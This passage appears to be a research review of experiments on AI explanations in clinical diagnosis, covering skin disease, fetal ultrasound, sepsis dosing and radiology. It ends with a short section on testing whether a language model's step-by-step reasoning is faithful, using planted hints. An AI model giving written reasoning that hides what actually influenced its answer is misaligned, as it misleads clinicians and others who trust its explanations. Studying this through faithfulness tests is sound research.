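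| | 2024 (116 clinicians) | 2025 (76 dermatologists) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy alone | 66.2% | Not tested |
| With predictions | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| With predictions and explanations | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Improved with explanations | 52 | 34 |
| Got worse with explanations | 34 | 20 |
| Did not change | 30 | 22 |

In a 2024 study, the AI's predictions made a statistically significant difference to clinicians' accuracy, but the explanations did not. Yet the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's by about 18%. Clinicians trusted the AI just as much when they read that its evidence was weak as when they read that it was strong, so they seem to have ignored the part of the explanation that could have warned them.

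Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often when they saw explanations. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, so the error recovery rate fell from 37.0% to 32.1%. The rise could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points. If the AI was right on 81% of the images, the paper's figures imply that clinicians agreed with its right answers about 82% of the time with explanations and 80% without them. These results show no sign that naming the features helped clinicians tell good advice from bad.

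The 2025 result is more encouraging. The 2.8-point gain in accuracy was statistically significant, although it amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist, since each diagnosed 16. In the 753 of 1,216 diagnoses for which the paper reports agreement with the AI, agreement rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. Because there were only two possible answers, that rise can explain at most 1.9 points of the gain. If those 753 diagnoses were typical, the dermatologists must also have rejected a few more of the AI's mistakes.

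The researchers suggest several reasons why the second experiment went better. Participants only had to give a diagnosis, without also rating their confidence and trust. They saw only the explanation the AI was most certain of, whereas the earlier system had displayed all of them. The AI was also more accurate, at 86.5%. A more accurate AI would make explanations look more useful even if their only effect was to make people follow its advice.

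The two results may not differ much. Among clinicians whose accuracy changed, 60% improved in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Chance could explain the difference between the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points.

The researchers had also changed the AI so that it could be trained on images nobody had annotated, giving the network one output for the diagnosis and another for the features. This improved its accuracy, but the diagnosis no longer followed from the features by a rule. In principle, the system could name two signs of melanoma and still call the mole a nevus. The experiment with the better result therefore used explanations that were less certain to be faithful to the model, which fits Hatherley and colleagues' claim that an explanation can help without matching it exactly.

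A more serious problem is that everyone saw the predictions first and the explanations second. In the 2025 experiment, participants diagnosed the same images again after an average of three weeks. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, but participants could have improved through practice without remembering any of the images, or tried harder the second time. One additional correct answer for every two or three dermatologists would account for the whole gain. However, accuracy hardly rose in the 2024 experiment, even though it used the same order and most participants were on their third round, so practice alone probably does not have a large effect. Showing explanations first to half of the participants would have helped to separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice or effort.

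Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked harder at cases in which they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, their eyes paused on the screen an average of 19.6 times when they disagreed and 14.2 times when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7, so the extra effort on disagreements was about the same.

Other research on named features is promising but limited. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies of such explanations in medical imaging. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of pregnancy scans useful about three quarters of the time. That figure reflects their opinion of the explanations, not whether their decisions improved. In another study, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with interactive explanations built on clinical concepts, whereas other radiologists had rated heat maps of such scans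 poorly.

### Comparing a fetus with earlier scans

Clinicians also reason from cases they remember. A sonographer might think a fetus is about 30 weeks old because it looks like other 30-week fetuses. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that estimates a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of the head and explains its estimates in the same way.

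Their *part-prototype model* stores small parts of images from its training data, called prototypes, and looks for similar parts in a new scan. It divides the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 age bands and gives each band a score:

$$s_c=\sum_j w_{cj}\,m_j$$

Here *mⱼ* is how closely some part of the new scan matches prototype *j*, and *w꜀ⱼ* is how much that prototype counts towards age band *c*. Suppose a scan matches one prototype at 0.9 and another at 0.4. If their weights are 2 and 1 for the band of 28 to 30 weeks, that band scores 2.2. If their weights are 1 and 3 for 30 to 32 weeks, that band scores 2.1, so the model would choose 28 to 30 weeks.

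The explanation shows the matching parts of the new and old scans side by side. The model had 65 prototypes, far too many to show a clinician, so the researchers removed the small weights. The four prototypes shown then accounted for an average of 80% of the model's reasoning, up from 42%. Like the curves in Amsterdam's welfare model, these comparisons are part of the actual calculation.

However, clinicians cannot see which feature makes two image parts match. It could be the shape of the skull, the texture of the brain or the brightness of the scan. One participant complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, and often had no apparent connection with the scan. Another could not understand why some explanations showed fetuses of completely different ages. The ages may have differed because Nicolson and colleagues let each prototype count towards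 several age bands.

Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 scans three times, at least a day apart, first alone, then with the model's estimates, and finally with its explanations too. Clinicians normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it, so none of them were experts at judging it by eye. Their average error was 23.5 days alone and 15.7 days with the model's estimates. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant improvement. The changes the paper lists for each clinician give a 95% interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

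The model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied it, but the explanations did not persuade them to. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their own estimates, while their trust in the model, if anything, fell. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" from 2.5 to 3.1, though neither change was significant. By the end, the clinicians were also less comfortable with using such software at work than at the start.

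The explanations imitated one kind of human reasoning, but Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this was not how sonographers think. Sonographers usually rely on measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before.

### How far advice moves an estimate

Someone estimating an age in days can follow advice partly, so researchers need a different measure from the one they use for yes-or-no answers. *Weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

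$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 210 days, the model advises 200, and the sonographer settles on 204. The weight of advice is (204 − 210)/(200 − 210), or 0.6. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. A negative value means the sonographer moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they went past it. When the first estimate is close to the advice, the small denominator can make the result extreme, so Nicolson and colleagues left out cases where the two were less than a week apart.

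The average weight of advice was 0.65 with the model's estimates alone and 0.71 with explanations, not a significant difference. This measure alone doesn't show whether clinicians were right to move towards the model's estimate, so the researchers also checked whether that estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one. When it was closer, moving towards it counted as appropriate reliance and not doing so as under-reliance. When it was not, moving towards it counted as over-reliance.

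In the example, if the fetus is 203 days old, the model is wrong by 3 days and the sonographer's first estimate by 7, so moving toward the model's estimate is appropriate. If the true age is 206 days, the model is wrong by 6 days and the first estimate by 4. Moving to 204 then counts as over-reliance, even though it cuts the sonographer's error to 2 days. The definition compares the model's error with that of the first estimate and does not consider whether the final answer improved.

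By this standard, reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, clinicians relied too little on the model, which was better than they were, about twice as often as they relied on it too much. Experiments with deliberately faulty models, such as the chest X-ray trial, test for the opposite mistake, over-reliance.

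### Whether clinicians know when explanations help

The average improvement was small, but results varied widely among the ten clinicians. With explanations, three reduced their average error by 6 or 7 days, while two increased it by more than 4 days. One of those two wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", while the other found them interesting. Some of this variation may be ordinary inconsistency, since people rarely repeat 65 estimates exactly, and no clinician did the task a second time without explanations for comparison.

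Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. But clinicians who afterwards rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more. The correlation between perceived helpfulness and change in error was −0.74, though with only ten people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. If this pattern holds up, a hospital could let clinicians try explanations and switch them off if they did not find them useful.

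An earlier study of intensive-care doctors gives less reason to rely on such opinions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 doctors to prescribe for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors chose the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor completed 16 cases, the first four for practice.

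Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, they saw only the patient's data. In the others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information shifted the prescriptions. The AI's recommendations shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour without explanations and 85 ml per hour with them. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without explanations.

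The explanations may have been too weak to add anything. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended doses for each group. Its explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. From this, a doctor could see why the patient belonged in the group, but not why the group should receive that dose. Some doctors said the listed measurements made little medical sense.

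Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of judging explanations by what doctors say about them. Ud Din and colleagues describe similar evidence from 27 ophthalmologists, who often thought they understood an AI's output better than they did.

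The sepsis study does not directly contradict the fetal-age study, because the two compared ratings with different outcomes. Nicolson and colleagues knew each fetus's age, so they could tell whether a clinician's estimates had improved. Nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis, so the sepsis researchers could only measure how closely doctors followed the AI. A doctor who found an explanation useful because it exposed a bad recommendation would rate the explanation highly and then ignore the recommendation, which would weaken the correlation between ratings and adherence even though the explanation had helped.

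### Unsafe recommendations on a simulated ward

The same research group then tested whether doctors would notice dangerous advice (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). They built a mock ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, prescribing once before and once after seeing an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because the doses were far too high or too low.

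The researchers asked whether the doctors would intervene if a machine were about to give the recommended doses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a second opinion, they caught 92% of the unsafe ones. Junior doctors asked for help 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors. When the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, only two doctors gave in, both of them junior.

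Doctors were sometimes influenced by recommendations they rejected. Average vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe recommendations and by only 0.01 after safe ones. The unsafe recommendations were further from what doctors would normally prescribe, so moving even a small part of the way towards them could change a dose considerably. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Recording only whether doctors accepted or rejected the advice would have missed this influence.

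In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 doctors whose eye movements they could record. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, although the researchers acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to rule out a difference. How much doctors looked at an explanation did not correlate with how useful they said it was.

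The study did not test whether explanations can expose unsafe advice, because the researchers showed the same explanations for each patient whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. Every doctor also saw explanations, so there was no comparison with doctors who saw only the recommended doses. The doctors probably caught most of the unsafe recommendations because the doses were extreme and they knew roughly what the patient needed.

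## Skin-disease explanations given to the public and to physicians

Someone who photographs a mole at home and asks an AI about it has much less medical knowledge for checking the answer than the doctors on the simulated ward. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The 2025 preprint contains the detailed tables, and its main results match the rounded figures in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article by the university department Columbia DBMI.

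### Two experiments with photographs

Members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Beforehand, they read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, which tells people to look for asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, a large diameter and change over time ("evolving"). Xu and colleagues had trained an image classifier to make the same decision. They chose the photographs so that each person saw ten of the classifier's right answers and two of its real mistakes, an accuracy of 83%, close to the 85% it achieved in testing.

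The physicians also saw 12 photographs, but had the harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses for each. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself) or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The AI was right about 79% of the photographs they saw. This made it look much better than it was, because its average accuracy on those four conditions in testing was only 48%.

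The researchers randomly assigned participants to four displays. One showed only the AI's diagnosis and confidence level. The other three also showed either a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a few bullet points written by the language model GPT-4V.

The classifier, not GPT-4V, made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's answer, and told it to explain the reason for that answer. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so nothing ensured that its explanation matched how the classifier had reached the answer. It also had no way to disagree. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the researchers were in effect asking GPT-4V to find signs of melanoma in the mole, although they had told it to list only signs it was certain of.

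Some participants first decided alone, then decided again after seeing the AI's output. The others saw the output from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. The comparisons with unaided accuracy come from the first group.

### How the public used right and wrong advice

Members of the public were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each display.

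| | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because there were only two possible answers, the figures also show that language-model explanations raised agreement with the AI's correct answers by 4.8 points more than the prediction alone did, and agreement with its wrong answers by 6.5 points more. The explanations made people follow the AI more, but there was no sign that they helped people judge when it was right.

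Language-model explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times out of six. As Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), "We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting." If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, they would be less accurate with its language-model explanations than with no AI when it was right in fewer than 61% of cases.

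The evidence that language-model explanations do extra harm when the AI is wrong is weaker than the headline figures suggest, partly because each person saw only two wrong answers. After adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, accuracy on those answers was 6.2 points worse with the explanations than with predictions alone, but the 95% interval runs from 13.7 points worse to 1.3 better. The extra benefit when the AI was right is not statistically significant either. The evidence is stronger when the two effects are combined. Accuracy differed by 34.5 points between right and wrong AI answers with language-model explanations and by 23.2 points with predictions alone, and chance would produce a gap that large between the two conditions about 3% of the time. The explanations therefore probably increased deference to the AI, but the size of the extra harm is uncertain.

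Nearly all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where the AI raised accuracy by 11.1 points, compared with only 0.5 points on melanomas. It mostly helped people avoid false alarms, which is useful, but a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

### Why poor explanations persuaded people

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. Zewe reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint partly supports this. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, language-model explanations raised accuracy by about 9 points more than similar photographs and 11 or 12 points more than heat maps. When the explanations were good, the language-model ones had no significant advantage.

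The pattern was different when the AI was wrong. Poor language-model explanations did not do significantly more harm than other poor explanations, but people were 12 points less accurate with good language-model explanations than with good heat maps. The researchers also did not assign explanation quality at random. The dermatologists may have given low ratings to explanations of unclear photographs, where people had the most to gain from an accurate AI. The results seem to show that people did not need a good explanation to be persuaded, but not that vagueness itself persuaded them.

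Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's explanations rarely included made-up signs of disease. More often, they included signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, an irregular but harmless mole was misclassified as a melanoma, and the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Anyone can confirm this from the photograph, but it can sound like proof to people who do not know how many harmless moles are also asymmetrical, and most people do not. Suppose 90% of the melanomas in a set are asymmetrical, and so are 60% of the harmless moles. If half of the photographs show melanomas, finding asymmetry raises the chance of melanoma only from 50% to 60%.

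The tutorial may have made this worse. Participants had just learned the ABCDE rule, and the researchers told GPT-4V to follow the same rule, so its explanations cited the features they were looking for. Xu and colleagues suggest two further reasons: prose takes less effort to use than a heat map or a set of photographs, and naming a feature such as an irregular border can lead people to see it. The experiment did not test either idea.

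Language-model explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong, so their doubts were a less reliable sign of a mistake.

### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. The AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The first diagnosis improved most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with language-model explanations (17.7 points). That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that any explanation made physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did. A radiology experiment with language-model explanations had a different result.

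When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to bad advice. However, the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their accuracy stays the same. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's mistakes would be a much better test of resistance.

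The public and the physicians also did different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of expertise. The researchers therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if all their correct answers were on photographs the AI also got right. After adjustment, the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

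This is better evidence that expertise protects people, but the measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance. A physician who ignores two wrong AI answers and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly has a 78% chance of getting both wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. Someone who knows more is less likely to be counted as deferential, even if they treat the AI the same way. The same problem affects the finding that deferential members of the public were less accurate on their own, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the rest. The people who most need help may well be the easiest to mislead, as Xu and colleagues argue, but the definition would produce some of this difference even if they weren't.

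Language-model explanations seemed to improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the match remained better than with the other displays when the AI was wrong. Judging from the reported p-value, only about 26 physicians contributed to the 0.49 figure, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.74. The correlation also appears to compare physicians with one another. If so, it shows that more accurate physicians were more confident, but not that each physician knew which of their own diagnoses to doubt.

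### Seeing the AI's answer first

Whether people decided before or after seeing the AI made almost no difference to their final accuracy. The differences were 0.5 points for the public and 2 points for the physicians, and neither was significant.

Seeing the AI first seemed to make the public more deferential. The share of deferential people was 7 to 10 percentage points higher with each of the four displays. None of these differences is significant alone, but they come from separate groups of people and are all in the same direction. Chance would produce the combined difference only about once in a thousand experiments. People may have followed both right and wrong answers more often, which could explain why their accuracy didn't change.

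The evidence about physicians is much weaker. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred to the AI particularly strongly when language-model explanations came first, but the adjusted increase was 12 points and could easily be due to chance. With predictions alone, there was no increase. The groups also differed in that people who saw the AI first gave their final answers with its output hidden. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for making clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, a design that other experiments have tested more directly.

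### A fairer model and its effect on skin-tone differences

Skin-disease models often do worse on dark skin, which is scarce in their training data. Only 13% of the photographs with expert skin-tone labels in Xu and colleagues' collection showed the two darkest of six skin types. To reduce the problem, the researchers trained a second network to predict skin tone from the classifier's internal representation of each photograph. They then trained the classifier to diagnose accurately while making that prediction harder. In simplified form, the classifier minimised

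$$L_{\text{diagnosis}}-\lambda L_{\text{skin tone}}$$

where each *L* measures how badly a network does its task, and *λ* sets how much weight fairness gets. The second network also receives the diagnosis, so the classifier does not have to discard real differences in how common each disease is among the groups. For the melanoma classifier, this cut the gap in balanced accuracy between light and dark skin from 9.1 points to 2.1, without reducing accuracy overall.

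When people used the AI, their own gaps also shrank, from 3.3 points to 1.7 for the public and from 4.6 to 2.9 for physicians, but neither reduction was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues note that the public's gap was significant before AI assistance and not afterwards, but this doesn't show that the gap changed, because a slightly smaller gap can fall just short of significance.

Even if the reduction is real, the explanations may not have contributed to it. Suppose someone is right on 71% of photographs of light skin and 68% of photographs of dark skin, and an AI is right on 83% of both. If this person copies the AI on a random half of the photographs, they will score 77% and 75.5% on average. The gap halves without the person learning anything about skin tone or understanding any explanation.

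The experiments cannot show how much the fairness training helped people, because nobody used a model without it. The researchers also selected the photographs to make the AI's answers fair across skin tones, which might have reduced people's skin-tone disparities even with an ordinary model. Xu and colleagues compare their findings with those of *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI with 84% accuracy reduced physicians' skin-tone disparities but one with 47% accuracy increased them. An explanation that makes people follow the AI more could therefore help or harm patients with dark skin, depending on the model.

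### Patients who ask chatbots

Participants in Xu and colleagues' experiments could not question a patient or examine the skin. They also could not use the whole ABCDE rule, because a single photograph does not show whether a mole has changed. Half of the photographs shown to the public were of melanomas, whereas most moles that worry people are harmless. Suppose only 1 in 100 is a melanoma, and an AI correctly identifies 85% of melanomas and 85% of harmless moles. About 95% of its melanoma warnings would be false, so a chatbot that wrote a convincing justification for every warning would mostly be justifying mistakes.

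One in three people in a poll by the health-research organisation KFF used AI chatbots for health advice, according to the trade publication DHInsights. These chatbots are much newer than GPT-4V and usually make the diagnosis themselves. They can also express doubt and answer questions, unlike the bullet points in the experiment, but they can still be poor at recognising skin disease. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 biopsied lesions. Each chose the right diagnosis from six options for about 42% of the lesions, while an image network first published in 2015 and retrained on skin photographs was right for 62%. Both chatbots said that a patient with a melanoma on the ear could go home. The 200 lesions were harder than average to diagnose, since a clinician had thought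 each one worth a biopsy.

Xu and colleagues suggest that AI tools for the public present their answers as preliminary information for a professional to check, and show how uncertain each answer is. They also suggest replacing prose with similar photographs, to encourage people to make their own comparisons. Their results give little support to this last suggestion, because when the AI was wrong, only language-model explanations did more harm than similar photographs.

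### Telling people about the AI's limitations

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether a warning about what the AI gets wrong makes people more careful. In the study, 418 people in the UK each saw 15 skin lesions with an AI's melanoma score, a heat map and a score for how reliable the prediction was. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

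The researchers first gave five groups different introductions to the AI. One group saw no examples of its predictions. Others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. The fifth group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer.

The people who learned about this weakness trusted the AI about 6 points more on a 100-point scale than those who saw no examples. Perhaps they took openness as a sign of quality, or felt they understood the AI better. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same examples without the warning, where the difference was only about 2 points and not significant. Whether the warning brought people's trust closer to the AI's real performance depended on how the researchers measured performance.

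Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, which is not surprising because participants were not told the true diagnoses and so could hardly learn when the AI was wrong. Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases people saw affected calibration far more than the introduction did. They take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the AI's performance, but the same pattern could appear even if nobody did. If everyone always rated their trust at 70, those who saw an AI that was right 70% of the time would appear perfectly calibrated, and those who saw one that was right 50% of the time would be 20 points off.

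Participants rated the predictions but did not make diagnoses, so the experiment measured trust, not reliance. They were also warned only that the AI could be fragile, and were not told which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

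## Language-model explanations in radiology

Language-model explanations did not help physicians diagnose skin disease any better than the AI's answer alone did. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report that radiologists were more accurate when a language model set out its reasoning step by step.

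The 101 participants were US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Working online in late 2025, they each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice that GPT-4 had generated from the description and scans, in one of three formats. The examples below are for an invented patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen.

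| Format | Invented example | Average length | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output (24 radiologists) | Appendicitis. The symptoms and the scan suggest it. | 63 words | 15 of 20 |
| Differential diagnosis (30) | 1. Appendicitis: fits the pain and the swollen appendix. 2. Crohn's disease: possible, but the small bowel looks normal. (Three more follow.) | 209 words | 13 of 20 |
| Chain of thought (23) | The pain is where the appendix lies, and fever suggests infection. The scan shows a swollen appendix with inflamed fat around it. The small bowel looks normal, which makes Crohn's disease unlikely. The diagnosis is appendicitis. | 189 words | 16 of 20 |

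GPT-4 was wrong in 25% of cases with standard output and 20% with chain of thought. When it gave a differential diagnosis, its first choice was wrong in 35% of cases, but the list included the right answer in 80%.

Spitzer and colleagues describe the standard output as a diagnosis without explanation, but it often included brief reasons. In a real example they print, about a patient with an eye cancer that had spread, the output mentions the masses in the eye and liver before giving the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compares long explanations with short ones more than with a diagnosis alone.

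### Where the gain came from

The first column of figures shows the difference in accuracy compared with the radiologists without AI, in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The other two show how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4.

| | Difference in accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 89% | 28% |
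| Differential diagnosis | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75 to 88% | 63 to 80% |
| Chain of thought | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 92% | 30% |

(The paper gives separate rates for advice with correct and incorrect explanations. The combined rates for standard output and chain of thought use the numbers of cases that its percentages imply.)

Radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with chain of thought than with standard output (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists becoming better at judging whether the advice was correct. LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a news release about the study, also reports that step-by-step explanations made doctors more likely to recognise errors. This is true compared with differential diagnoses, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with chain of thought as with standard output.

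Chain of thought improved radiologists' accuracy over standard output because they followed more right answers from GPT-4. In 100 cases, standard output would give 75 right answers, and radiologists would follow about 66.7 of them. Chain of thought would give 80, and they would follow about 73.9. This difference of 7.2 points equals the whole gain in accuracy, so cases with wrong advice contributed almost nothing. About 4.5 of the points came from GPT-4 being right more often, and 2.7 from radiologists accepting more of its right answers.

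The 4.5 points depend on GPT-4 getting one more case right out of 20, which could easily be luck. Prompting a model to reason step by step can improve its answers, but a hospital could get the benefit of better advice without showing anyone the reasoning.

Whether radiologists accepted a diagnosis also doesn't seem to have depended on sound reasoning. When the model gave chain-of-thought explanations, they followed 90.8% of its correct diagnoses if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it contained an error.

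Radiologists shown GPT-4's chain of thought usually did not reach the right diagnosis after rejecting wrong advice. GPT-4 alone was right in 80% of cases and was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so this group must have been right in fewer than 80%. About 74 of every 100 cases were ones they got right by following right advice, so at most 6 more correct diagnoses could have come from the 20 cases with wrong advice. Their error recovery rate was therefore no higher than about 30%, although they rejected 70% of the wrong answers.

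The differential diagnoses appear to have led to much more over-reliance, but the harm they did is hard to judge because the paper does not report how often the group without AI gave the same wrong answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities can seem complete and discourage doctors from thinking of others.

Other analyses give mixed evidence that the explanations themselves helped. After the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with standard output (interval 1.1 to 2.5). But adjusting for decision time and text length cut the advantage to 2.5 points. The second adjustment may be too strict, since explanations could help through their length and the extra time people spend on them.

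The researchers also compared cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. Doctors' accuracy was 94.0% with chain of thought and 89.6% with standard output, not a significant difference. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases and are so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all of them. If so, the comparison cannot show whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes.

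The results were similar for the ten easier and ten harder cases, and for radiologists with more and less experience. Among the 57 general radiologists, the advantage of chain of thought over standard output narrowly missed statistical significance, even in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. On cases in their own field, specialists scored 13.0 points higher with chain of thought and 7.9 points higher with standard output than specialists without AI. These groups are too small to show whether specialization changes the benefit.

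### Why the skin-disease result was different

In the skin-disease experiment, Xu and colleagues estimated that language-model explanations made physicians 8.1 points less accurate than the prediction alone did, with an interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. A true benefit of 0.3 to 4.4 points would fit both experiments. But chance would produce a gap this large between the two estimates only about one time in twenty, so the differences between the experiments probably matter.

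| | Skin disease | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 primary care physicians | 101 radiologists |
| Right without AI | 11.5% | Roughly 62 to 68% |
| What they could check | A photograph | A short case description and scans |
| Source of the explanation | GPT-4V, justifying another model's answer | GPT-4, explaining its own answer |
| Comparison condition | Diagnosis and confidence level | Diagnosis, often with brief reasons |
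| The AI's answers | From the same model in every display | Different in each format |

(The radiologists' unaided accuracy is an estimate from the other figures in the paper.)

The last row shows the only difference between the experiments whose effect can be worked out from the published figures. The radiologists who got the best explanations also got the best advice. The difference in advice accounts for more than half of the radiologists' 7.2-point gain, but not for the rest of the gap between the experiments.

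Expertise may explain the rest. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch bad explanations. Radiologists could do this more often than primary care physicians, who seldom knew the right diagnosis. But the radiologists did not reject more wrong advice with the long explanations than with standard output, as they should have if expertise had made the explanations useful in this way.

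The kind of evidence an explanation refers to may also matter. A radiologist can quickly compare a statement about the patient's history with the case description, while checking a statement that a rash has "irregular borders" requires judging a photograph. Neither experiment varied the kind of evidence. Written explanations can still be unsafe in radiology. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that they led to significant over-reliance among 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays.

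The comparison conditions probably do not explain why the radiology result was better. The radiologists' standard output already included brief reasons, which, if they help at all, should have made the benefit of longer explanations look smaller. But the physicians in the skin-disease experiment always saw the AI's confidence level. The radiologists saw none, so they might have relied on the explanation to judge how certain the answer was. This is also conjecture, and testing it would require giving both groups of doctors the same advice with and without each feature.

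### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

GPT-4's step-by-step explanation reads like a record of how it reached the diagnosis, but it may not be faithful. Researchers often test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint:

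$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{switched to the hinted answer and mentioned the hint}}{\text{switched to the hinted answer}}$$

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 10 of those 40, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the model didn't switch to the hinted answer.

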